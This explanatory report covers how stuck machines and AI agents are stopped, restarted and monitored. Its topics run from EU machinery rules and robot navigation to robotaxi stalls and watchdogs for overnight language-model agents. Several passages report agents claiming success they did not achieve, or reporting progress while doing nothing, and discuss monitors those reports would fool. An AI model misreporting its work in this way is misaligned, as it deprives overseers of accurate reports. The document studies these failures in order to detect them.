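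The controller might respond to a jam by briefly reversing the belt and trying again, but it should count these attempts. A box still stuck after two or three tries probably needs a person to free it, and each further try can damage the box or overheat the motor. The conveyor should then enter PackML's Held state, or Aborted if the fault is serious. If a sensor shows that the next conveyor is full, this one should enter the Suspended state and wait.

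The person who clears the jam faces a separate danger, because a stretched belt can jump forward when the box comes free, even with the motor off. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to prevent accidental blockages as far as they can. Where a blockage is still likely, they must provide the devices and tools for clearing it safely, when appropriate, and explain in the instructions how to use them.

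### Why a reset must not restart the machine

Suppose a technician presses the emergency stop and climbs into the robot's area to free a box. A colleague outside notices the pressed button and releases it, perhaps without looking inside. If releasing the button started the robot, the robot would hit the technician, even though the colleague only meant to reset the button.

For this reason, releasing the emergency stop may only permit a restart. A separate command has to cause it. A common way to build this into the control logic is:

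```
run = (start pressed OR already running)
      AND emergency stop released
      AND gate closed
```

The "already running" condition keeps `run` true after the operator lets go of the start button. Pressing the emergency stop makes `run` false. When the emergency stop is released, `run` stays false because nobody is pressing start and the robot isn't already running. It also stays false when the power returns after a failure or when someone closes the gate.

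The design fails if the start button jams in the pressed position or the engineer replaces it with a switch that stays on, because the robot would then start when the colleague released the emergency stop. A safer design responds only when the button changes from unpressed to pressed while all the other conditions are already true. In a real machine, the safety-related part of this logic also has to meet the required reliability grade, so an ordinary program isn't enough. The ISO robot standard treats the restart interlock and its reset as a safety function.

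Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an operator should be able to check from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system should prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine has to give a warning signal before starting, and people need time to leave or to prevent the start.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. Machines placed on the market under the directive before then can stay there. The 2025 robot standards gained legal standing in September 2026, so a robot that follows them counts as meeting the requirements they cover. However, IBF Solutions notes that this standing is under the old directive, so manufacturers planning for 2027 need to check the standards' status under the Regulation.

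The European Union sets out three kinds of stop:

- A normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete standstill, after which the actuators lose their energy supply.
- An operational stop leaves the energy on for practical reasons. The control system has to monitor and maintain the standstill.
- An emergency stop ends the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It has to work in every operating mode and may trigger protective movements, such as moving a press away from a trapped hand.

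The normal and operational stops roughly match categories 1 and 2, although a category 0 stop can also be a normal stop if it is safe. The Regulation does not require an emergency stop on portable hand-held machines or on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

Stop controls take priority over start controls, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. Where machines work together, a stop must also reach any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, so stopping a robot may mean stopping the conveyor that feeds it. If the power or the network connection fails or comes back, the machine must not start unexpectedly or drop a part it is holding. The arm holding the casting therefore can't use an electromagnet with no backup.

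Restarting a machine after any stop requires a deliberate action on a control, except that a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A packer in the Suspended state can therefore resume when bottles arrive if its guards keep people away from the moving parts.

The Regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that their behavior or logic can change after the manufacturer has built them. An example is a robot that learns better ways to pick up boxes. The same stopping and restarting rules apply to it, along with these requirements:

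- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while it is learning.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and this data must remain available for a year.

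The robot can therefore learn a faster path to the boxes, but it must not learn to ignore the sensor that triggers its protective stop. The restriction on settings also applies to machines that don't learn. Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behavior need a special conformity assessment.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the general AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add them through further legislation that applies by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing safety requirements apply fully in the meantime, although no harmonized standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation.

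Driverless mobile machines have additional rules because the person responsible may be watching from elsewhere. European Union rules allow a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices must be working. The machine must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, and it must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A watchdog timer performs this function.

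## How robots, driverless vehicles and spacecraft handle being stuck

Unlike a factory machine, which usually has someone nearby who can clear a jam or reload it, a delivery robot, driverless taxi or space probe may be far from help. It has to detect that it is stuck, try whatever remedies it has and, if they fail, wait where it will do as little harm as possible.

### How a mobile robot detects that it is stuck

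ROS 2 is a widely used collection of open-source robot software, and Nav2 is the part that drives a mobile robot from one place to another. During a drive, a component called a progress checker compares the robot's position with one it stored earlier. By default, Nav2 requires the robot to get 0.5 meters away from the stored position within 10 seconds:

```
if distance(current position, stored position) > 0.5 m:
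    store the current position and restart the clock
else if more than 10 s have passed:
    report that the robot is making no progress
```

A robot that rocks 20 cm back and forth against a table leg fails this check, but one that keeps circling a large table passes indefinitely because the checker doesn't measure distance to the goal. The basic checker also fails a robot that spends more than ten seconds turning on the spot. Nav2's alternative, *PoseProgressChecker*, also counts a turn of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as progress.

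The time limit has to suit the robot's speed. The defaults require a robot to cover half a meter in 10 seconds, an average of 0.05 meters per second. A robot moving at 0.04 meters per second would need 12.5 seconds and would fail the check without being stuck. *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2* (ninamwa, 2020) describes a user who ran into this problem after lowering a robot's speed. The documentation quoted in the post recommends giving slow robots more time, although this also delays the detection of real jams.

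When the robot fails the check, Nav2's standard configuration works through a series of recovery actions:

1. Clear the stored map of obstacles, which may still contain a person who has walked away. The sensors then fill it in again.
2. Turn 90 degrees on the spot.
3. Wait five seconds in case the obstacle moves.
4. Back up 30 cm.

After each recovery action, the robot tries to drive on. If it fails again, it moves to the next action. After six retries, Nav2 stops retrying and reports the failure to the software that set the goal. More retries would help with brief obstructions, such as a cart that someone is about to move, but a robot that keeps turning and backing up in a narrow hospital corridor gets in people's way.

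### When every path looks unsafe

A robot can also stop when nothing is touching it. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot problem", in which a crowd becomes so complex that the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves, although a person could usually walk through the same crowd.

Uncertainty about where people will go seems an obvious reason for a robot to get stuck. Suppose two people walk toward a robot in a corridor 6 meters wide, one in the middle of each half, and the robot's planner avoids every spot that either might reach. If its predictions of their sideways positions three seconds ahead can be off by up to 1.8 meters either way, each person blocks a strip 3.6 meters wide. The two strips cover the whole corridor, so the planner finds no path, even though both people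 would probably walk straight past.

Better predictions would narrow the strips, but Trautman and Krause argued that this would not solve the problem. In a dense crowd there may be no gap, even for a robot that knows exactly where everyone would otherwise walk. People get through because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore had the planner predict the paths of the robot and the people together:

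probability of a set of paths ∝ how likely each path is on its own × how well the paths keep clear of one another

If the robot keeps to the right and the person on that side moves half a meter over, both paths are plausible and nobody collides, so this set of paths scores well. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable set, watches how people respond and recalculates.

On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, this planner found paths about as good as the pedestrians' own, or better. Recorded people can't react to a robot, so the test couldn't show whether real pedestrians would make room. Someone looking at a phone might not, and the robot would still have to brake. A planner that expects too much cooperation could drive into people instead of freezing.

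### Robot arms run by language models

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lifting a pot while keeping it level or hanging a mug on a rack. The agents worked from camera images and moved the arms with single commands or short programs. An agent ended an attempt by calling `done` and claiming success or failure. Software checked the outcome, but the agent did not see the result. This separates doing the task from recognizing that it is done, as VIGIL does for simulated homes.

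Nine combinations of model and harness tried each task three times. Of the 675 attempts, 184 succeeded and 491 failed. In 74 of the failures (15%), the agent claimed success, and these false claims made up 30% of all claims of success. In 345 of the failures (70%), the agent made no claim, nearly always because it hit a limit on tool calls or time.

| Model and harness | Successes (of 75) | False claims of success | No claim |
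|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 55 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, shared harness | 37 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 11 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, shared harness | 15 | 19 | 38 |

Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, so the fact that it made only one false claim isn't evidence of good judgment. Because Astra ran only in Codex, the results can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

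Some of the limits were tight. The researchers' own solution for lifting the pot used all 42 tool calls agents were allowed. An agent could save calls by combining several movements in one program. The four combinations that relied most on programs hit the call limit in 6% of attempts, compared with 57% for the others. An attempt that ended at this limit may therefore reflect how the agent grouped its commands rather than its ability to recognize success.

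The robot also failed to complete 4,045 individual actions. The motion planner rejected about half of them, and the software stopped another 1,810 after the movement stalled. Simulated time had advanced in 2,783 of the failures, so the arm or an object might have moved. An agent that repeats a failed command could therefore start from the wrong position.

Lyu and colleagues did not test a physical robot. On one, a budget limit could end the run while the arms are holding a pot in the air, and the agent could no longer lower it. The harness or the robot's own controller would have to lower the pot, or at least hold it steady until someone arrives.

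### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

Under SAE J3016, SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation, a vehicle that can't or shouldn't finish its trip has to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A level 3 system can ask a person in the car to take over, but a level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, has to reach that condition without such help.

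The definition allows the car to stop in its lane or to move out of traffic first. The two differ in what they require and in the risks they leave:

| | Stopping in the lane | Pulling over |
|---|---|---|
| What has to work | The brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Steering, a view of the neighboring lanes, and software that can find a free space |
| Time spent driving with the fault | Seconds | Longer, especially on a road without a shoulder |
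| Main danger | Another vehicle hits the car, or the car blocks the road | The car hits something while changing lanes |
| Passengers | May have to get out among moving vehicles | Can usually get out at the roadside |

Whether a driverless car should stop in its lane or pull over depends on the fault. If it can no longer detect what is beside it, it should probably brake in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. A car whose only problem is an uncertain reading of a traffic light still has working brakes, steering and sensors, so it can look for somewhere to park.

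Smith has argued for several years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the definition needs a minimum requirement. He thinks a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance, where a human driver wouldn't pause, arguably belongs at level 3.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early operations and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

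According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests from the cars rose well above normal, and cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to depots. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped before an intersection and others in the middle of one, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

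A small shortage of remote workers can cause long delays. Suppose 20 workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total, while 44 arrive each minute. The backlog grows by four a minute, so after 55 minutes, 220 cars are waiting and a new request takes five and a half minutes to reach a worker. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car. Smith adds that stuck robotaxis were blocking each other. Workers who answer requests in order of arrival could then release a car that can't move until the one in front of it does.

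Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, though Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since it is nearly twice the number of robotaxis in the area. According to the agency, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

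Emergency staff also had trouble reaching the company. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they once waited 53 minutes. The power cut had overloaded both the cars' source of help and the hotline the city needed to get them moved.

It is unclear how far Waymo suspended the service on its own initiative. The filing attributes the decision to road conditions, but GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, says the mayor had messaged Waymo's co-chief executive to demand the suspension.

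Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Both changes should shorten the queue, but the filing does not mention a rule for a car that gets no answer. A car that pulled over after, for example, a minute of waiting would do less harm even if the remote workers were overwhelmed again.

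The power cut also came up when Waymo applied to expand in California. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, then approved the application in August 2026. They ruled the protest outside the scope of their review. Under state law, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars can operate on public roads.

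### Other stranded robotaxis in 2026

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, according to Newsday, and reported no injuries. Some passengers were in the middle of fast-moving traffic. A police officer quoted by Reuters said the doors could be opened but some passengers hesitated to get out. The cause was still under investigation at the time of these early reports, and it is unclear from them whether the cars could have pulled over.

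A stuck car that keeps waiting can run out of power, as happened in a smaller case in San Francisco. After a July 4 fireworks display, heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars, and tow trucks later removed others. One car drove over a lit firework and caught fire, which *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports.

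Waymo's cars have also kept driving when they should have stopped. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after some entered work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The state called the incursions an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in every market. There is no evidence that the changes after the power cut contributed to the incursions. Still, a company that makes its cars more likely to proceed has to test them both where they should proceed and where they should stop.

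### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

A probe coasting between planets can usually wait safely, because it isn't in anyone's way and is very unlikely to hit anything. Engineers rely on this when they design a safe mode. If the onboard software detects a serious fault, it suspends the scientific work and switches off equipment the probe doesn't need. It turns any solar panels toward the Sun, keeps the temperature within limits, and listens for instructions from Earth. These tasks continue in safe mode because the probe would lose power or contact if it shut down completely.

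Waiting is much more dangerous during an engine burn that puts a probe into orbit around a planet. If the engine stops early, the probe may fly past the planet and be unable to try to enter orbit again for years. Engineers therefore often program the probe to continue the burn despite faults that would normally trigger safe mode.

Safe mode also depends on a working radio. If the receiver fails, nobody on Earth can tell the probe to switch to a spare. A command-loss timer deals with this. Every command from Earth resets it, and if none arrives within a set period, the software tries other equipment in case the receiver has failed.

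NASA's Voyager 2 was programmed to switch to its backup receiver if it received no command for seven days. In April 1978, controllers had sent no command for a week, so the software made the switch, although the main receiver was still working. It turned out that the backup could no longer adjust to changes in the signal's frequency. About 12 hours later, the software switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed permanently.

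The controllers had to wait another seven days for the timer to switch to the backup again. They got a command through by calculating the frequency that the damaged receiver would pick up, allowing for the motion of the probe and the Earth. Voyager 2 went on to fly past Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune with that receiver.

The timer caused an unnecessary switch because the software couldn't distinguish a broken receiver from controllers who had sent nothing. It then saved the mission a week later. A longer limit would have made the false alarm less likely but delayed the switch to the backup receiver when it was needed. Sending a routine command every few days would have prevented the false alarm without changing the limit.

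### When standing still is safe

A machine can safely stand still if nobody else needs the space, nothing around it requires it to act, and it can remain stable until help arrives. A probe between planets normally meets all three conditions. A robotaxi stopped in an intersection fails the first because other traffic needs the space, even if its brakes are on and nobody inside is in danger. A stalled robot may only be late if it stops in a wide hall, but it is a hazard if it stops in a fire exit.

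The designer also needs a realistic estimate of how long help will take, because a stopping place that is acceptable for one minute may not be acceptable for 20. Futurism reports that San Francisco's calls to Waymo about driverless-car incidents have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

The risk from stopping also depends on how many machines might stop for the same reason. If each of 800 cars independently spends 1% of its time waiting for help, about eight are waiting at any moment. But a power cut or software fault can stop hundreds at once, with no more remote workers or tow trucks than usual, so a response that is safe for one car can block a city when the whole fleet does it.

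A stuck machine that can still move safely should usually go to a better place before it waits. A delivery robot can back out of a doorway, and a car with working sensors can park. If the fault makes moving more dangerous than staying, the machine should stop at once and warn the people around it. A language-model agent partway through converting an online shop's order records faces a similar choice. Customers keep placing orders while it waits, so it may be safer to finish or undo the conversion before stopping.

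## Noticing a stalled agent when nobody is watching

Nav2's progress checker can detect a stuck robot by measuring how far it has moved, but a software agent has no position to measure. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight therefore has to choose other signs of progress and set up a way to check them.

Suppose the online shop's developer has an agent convert copies of 48,000 old order records to a new format between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. If all goes well, the agent converts 100 records a minute.

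### Three questions and three signals

A monitor for this run has to answer three questions, and each needs its own signal:

| Question | Signal | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the process alive? | A heartbeat, which is a short message sent at regular intervals | The harness has crashed | A command is waiting for a keypress |
| Is it doing anything? | The time since a tool call last started or finished | A command is waiting for a keypress | The agent keeps rereading the same file |
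| Is the task advancing? | The number of correctly converted records | The agent keeps rereading the same file | Problems that the count doesn't cover, such as a deleted backup |

The developer can build the monitor in four steps:

1. Have the harness send a heartbeat every ten seconds.
2. Have it record the time at which each tool call starts and finishes.
3. Write a separate script that counts the correct records every five minutes.
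4. On another machine, run a program that collects these values and applies the rules below.

```
every minute:
    if no heartbeat has arrived for 2 minutes:
        status = "dead or unreachable"
    else if the run is waiting for an approval:
        status = "paused"
    else if the count has risen in the last 30 minutes:
        status = "advancing"
    else if a tool call started or finished in the last 30 minutes:
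        status = "active but not advancing"
    else:
        status = "inactive"
```

The monitor checks the count before the tool calls because a single command might convert records for hours, advancing the task while the agent makes no new calls. A pause has its own status because an agent waiting for permission has not failed, but the monitor should still remind someone to answer.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for such reports, which no standards body has adopted. In this design, agents send their state to a server, and only the server can label an agent `unreachable` (it has missed a heartbeat) or `stalled` (it is alive but its work isn't advancing). Tasks waiting for input or approval have separate states, and the server doesn't count them as stalled.

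### Why the timer has to be outside the agent

Engineers have long used watchdog timers in embedded systems, the small computers inside devices such as pumps and car brakes. A pump's watchdog might count down from one second, while the pump's software reads its sensors, sets the motor speed and resets the countdown 20 times a second. If the software freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the processor or switches off the pump.

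The watchdog is usually a separate circuit, often with its own clock, so it keeps counting when the software freezes. A timer inside the same program could freeze with it. For the same reason, the agent's monitor should be a separate process, preferably on another machine. If both run on the developer's laptop and it goes to sleep, the monitor stops along with the agent and no alarm goes off.

The monitor can fail too. A simple safeguard is to have it send a message to an outside service every ten minutes. If a message doesn't arrive, the service phones the developer.

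A watchdog also depends on where the software resets it. If an engineer puts the reset in a routine that the hardware triggers at fixed intervals, the resets continue even when the main program has frozen. The same mistake is easy to make in a harness:

```
in a background thread:
    every 10 seconds: send heartbeat

in the main loop:
    response = ask_model(conversation, tools)
    result = run_tool(response.tool_call)    # waits for a keypress
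```

The heartbeat thread runs independently of the main loop, so it keeps sending signals all night while the tool waits for a keypress, and the monitor reports the process as healthy.

Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend sending the heartbeat from the main loop, together with a counter that goes up whenever the agent makes progress. But a main loop that simply waits for a 20-minute test can't send anything either, so the monitor would report a working agent as dead. The harness can avoid this by waiting in short intervals:

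```
start the tool call
while the tool call is running:
    wait 10 seconds
    send heartbeat(counter)
counter = counter + 1
```

The heartbeats now show that the loop works, and the unchanged counter shows that the current step hasn't finished. The counter would still go up if the agent read the same file 200 times, so we can use it to answer the second question but not the third.

### Why silence and error logs mislead

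An alarm that goes off when an agent stops sending messages can flag an agent that is working normally. Claude Fable 5.1 writes few updates during long work, and Anthropic reports that users see it go quiet for minutes at a time. The model may also have written notes that never reached the screen, because the default display setting returns them empty. A developer can turn on the display of these notes, but even then a quiet agent may still be working normally.

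Messages aren't proof of progress either. The Cursor user's agent, described earlier, kept replying that it was working on a step while doing nothing. Anthropic suggests instructing Fable 5 to check every progress claim against a tool result, and says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests. That makes the agent's reports more useful in the morning, but a frozen agent can't report anything. Anthropic suggests using scheduled jobs to check on runs that last hours.

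Error logs also miss many failures. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 example multi-agent systems and classified 75.17% of the failures across its experiments as silent, meaning that the system returned a plausible but unusable answer and no explicit error. Nearly all of these answers were incomplete or factually wrong.

A log that records only exceptions (6.38% of the failures) and timeouts (1.86%) would catch about 8% of the failures, well short of the remaining quarter that were explicit. Most of the other explicit failures were apparently empty answers, which a monitor would find only if it checked for them.

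These figures are a reason to check results, but they don't measure how often agents stall overnight. Ma and colleagues stopped every run after ten minutes. The models they compared were also small or are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

### When an agent is busy but getting nowhere

One pattern that Ma and colleagues describe would pass both a heartbeat check and an activity check. In a system with separate agents for planning and carrying out the work, one agent found the correct answer, but another repeatedly rejected it and asked for more work until time ran out. A model judging such a run afterwards could mark it as a success because the correct answer appeared in the log.

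Some frameworks try to detect this kind of stall from the agent's actions. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), OpenHands uses fixed rules to look for five patterns of stagnation. This detector sets the `STUCK` status that Wang and colleagues found in the OpenHands source code. LangGraph just counts steps, and its default limit of 25 would end a healthy 300-step run less than a tenth of the way through.

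*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple check for repetition. The monitor turns each action and its result into a short code, then compares it with the codes from recent steps. This catches an agent that rereads an unchanged file, but it would miss one that repeats a command that prints the current time, because each result is different. The guide also suggests measuring the similarity between consecutive actions and treating a score above 0.95 as a warning. That would probably raise false alarms during the order conversion, because converting records 1 to 100 looks very much like converting records 101 to 200.

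An external measure avoids both problems. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a system in which a separate process checks real-world signals instead of relying on the agent's account. For the shop, the counting script could compare each converted order's total with the original and count only the orders that match. As with any completion check, the agent should not be able to change the script.

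For a coding task, the measure might be the number of tests passed. The monitor should store the highest number so far, because an agent that breaks three tests and then repairs them moves the count from 40 to 37 and back without making progress. Even a useful measure can stay flat for a long time, since an agent may need two hours to find the cause of a bug and then fix ten failing tests with one edit.

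Searching an agent's code can reveal some endless loops before an unattended run starts. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for places where an agent could repeat costly operations without an effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 code repositories. This kind of search can't find a command that will stall the agent by waiting for a keypress.

### Choosing a time limit

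Suppose an operator runs 20 agents overnight, each taking 300 steps, and one legitimate step in 1,000 lasts more than 30 minutes. If the monitor raises an alarm after 30 minutes on one step, the expected number of false alarms is:

20 × 300 × 1/1,000 = 6 a night

A longer limit reduces the false alarms but delays the detection of real stalls. How much it helps depends on how quickly long steps become rare. The table assumes that doubling the limit leaves a quarter as many legitimate steps above it, and that two agents really stall each night:

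| Limit | False alarms a night | Share of alarms that are real | Delay before each real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 8% | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 25% | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1.5 | 57% | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 0.4 | 84% | 2 hours |

An agent that takes 300 steps in an eight-hour overnight run averages 1.6 minutes per step. A 30-minute delay therefore means about 19 fewer steps, and a two-hour delay means 75 fewer, a quarter of the total.

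The best limit depends on what the alarm does. Six false alarms a night are harmless if they only make the monitor look at the process list, but far too many if each one phones the developer, who will probably start ignoring them. The operator can therefore use two limits, with an automatic check after 30 minutes and a phone call after two hours if the check finds no explanation.

Separate limits for different kinds of steps are often better still. If five of the six long steps are full test runs, a two-hour limit for those leaves about one false alarm a night, and the monitor still detects stalls in other steps within 30 minutes. Gosmar and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent declare a maximum duration when it starts a task.

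The limit for the progress measure should be based on past runs. If 5 of 100 successful runs went more than three hours without a newly passing test, a three-hour limit would raise about one false alarm a night across 20 similar agents.

### Whether early signs of failure justify a restart

A monitor could also try to predict failure and restart an agent that seems to be doing badly. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the first part of a run could be used to predict which attempts at the same task would succeed. They used 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and harness.

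In most of their experiments, the researchers used the first 20,000 tokens of each run. By then, in the largest set of runs, 87.5% of the agents still working had run a test and 32.8% had edited code. The researchers tried several predictors, including counts of errors and repeated commands, and a small language model trained on the runs. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. The trained model did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the other predictors did about the same.

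A predictor can look much better if the test mixes different tasks, because it can score well just by identifying the hard ones. Across all tasks, knowing only how often agents solve each task was enough to rank a successful run above a failed one 97% of the time. But a second attempt at a hard task faces the same difficulty.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recorded runs to estimate what would happen if the monitor stopped an attempt at 20,000 tokens and started a fresh one, with both attempts sharing one token budget. Letting the first attempt continue was better in 216 of the 224 configurations tested, counting both tasks solved and tokens used. Seven were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting solved 0.0033 percentage points more tasks but used more tokens.

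With a budget of 75,000 tokens, one combination solved 28.7% of tasks without restarts. When the monitor restarted the lowest-scoring half of the runs, the share solved fell to 20.7% and average token use rose slightly. Each new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the code from the beginning.

Restarting an agent can solve more tasks if the new run keeps the first attempt's work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite FailFast-RestartSmart, which passes the code edits from a stopped run to its replacement. In one setting, this raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%.

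These results apply to agents that are still working. Continuing unchanged won't help an agent that is stuck waiting for a keypress, so the results aren't evidence against interrupting it. The runs also used open models on fairly short programming tasks, and early signs might be more informative with other models or predictors. For now, there is good reason to act on an observed stall, but little reason to abort a run because its first steps look unpromising.

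### Limits fixed before the run

A monitor can miss a stall, so the operator also needs a limit on how much a run can use. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a harness in which every step has a maximum number of attempts, and a check that the agent can't edit decides whether the step is complete. A failed step can also send work back to an earlier one, which they call a repair. The most attempts a run can make is:

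(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here R is the number of repair rounds allowed, and each m is the maximum number of attempts for one step. If the order conversion allows 2 attempts to export the records, 10 to convert them and 3 to verify them, one round has at most 15 attempts. With two repair rounds after the first round, the whole run has at most 45. The developer can calculate this maximum before going home, but it limits the cost only if each attempt also has a limit on tokens or time.

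The proof that such a run always ends rests on three main assumptions:

- Every call to the agent and to the checker eventually ends.
- The run never pauses to wait for a person.
- All steps share a single repair budget, which nothing resets during the run. If each step had its own and a repair restored it, two steps could send work back to each other forever.

The first assumption excludes the stalls a watchdog is meant to catch. A tool that waits forever for a keypress never returns, so the harness never counts the next attempt. The proof therefore doesn't remove the need for a watchdog, because a time limit that interrupts hung calls makes the first assumption true in practice.

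Bhardwaj and colleagues also set a time limit and reserve part of it for a handoff, in which the agent writes down what it has done. With an eight-hour limit and a 15-minute reserve, work ends after 7 hours and 45 minutes at the latest. The final check may run past the limit, because cutting it short would leave no verdict. By default, their software allows each check as much time as the whole run, so a run with an eight-hour limit could take up to 16 hours unless the check has a shorter limit.

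Their own software shows why operators should test time limits. It originally checked the limit only between attempts, so one run with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. When the researchers fixed this, they found that 65 of their 69 ready-made task setups allowed only 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, although a real agent typically took 48 seconds for one turn. Nobody had noticed because the limit had never interrupted an attempt.

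A similar fault affected a rule meant to stop a run after several attempts in a row made no changes. The software compared the files with their state at the start of the run, so a single early edit made every later attempt look productive. An operator can find such faults by setting a two-second limit on a command that takes a minute, or by running a script that does nothing, and checking whether the run stops when it should.

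### What the monitor should do, in order

When the monitor finds a stall, it should begin with the response that disturbs the least work:

1. Prompt the agent. If the run ended on a promise, "continue" may be enough. If the agent is busy but not advancing, the message can list what it has already tried and ask for a different approach. ImpasseBench's monitor used a similar reminder. A prompt won't help while the harness is waiting for a tool, because the model can't read it until the tool returns.
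2. Retry the stuck call. The harness ends the hung command, gives the agent any output it produced, and lets it try again. This is suitable only if the command is safe to repeat.
3. Restart the agent. The monitor first saves the log and confirms that the old process has ended, then starts a new one with the existing files and a short account of the work so far.
4. Make a safe stop. If the restart fails, the monitor ends the run in a way that leaves the shop's data in a safe condition.
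5. Alert a person. The message should name the failed signal, when it last changed, what the monitor has already tried, and what help the run needs.

Each response to a stall needs its own time limit, or the monitor can get stuck too. If the monitor allows 30 minutes to detect a stall, 5 for the prompt, 10 for the retry and 15 for the restart, it begins the safe stop after an hour.

The monitor can skip responses that can't work. If the harness has crashed, it can't deliver a prompt, so the monitor restarts it first. If the agent needs a password, only a person can help. If the agent is damaging data, the monitor should immediately stop it and alert someone.

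### When an automatic restart makes matters worse

A restart is useful when the fault is in the process itself, such as a crashed harness or a lost connection. It can do harm in these cases:

- The cause is still there. If the disk is full, the new agent will fail as well. With a restart every 20 minutes for eight hours, and 20,000 tokens spent exploring the code each time, the night's 24 restarts use 480,000 tokens and convert nothing.
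- The step was only slow. If a test run takes 40 minutes and the monitor restarts the agent after 30, the test can never finish. The false alarm has turned a working run into one that fails every time.
- The old agent is still running. A missing heartbeat may only mean that the network has failed. Two agents could then edit the same records.
- The interrupted step had effects outside the harness. If the agent had sent 180 of 300 customer emails, a new agent that starts the list again will send those 180 twice.
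- Many agents stalled for the same reason. If a provider's service fails and 20 agents restart at the same moment, their requests can overload it again. Random delays between the restarts reduce this risk.

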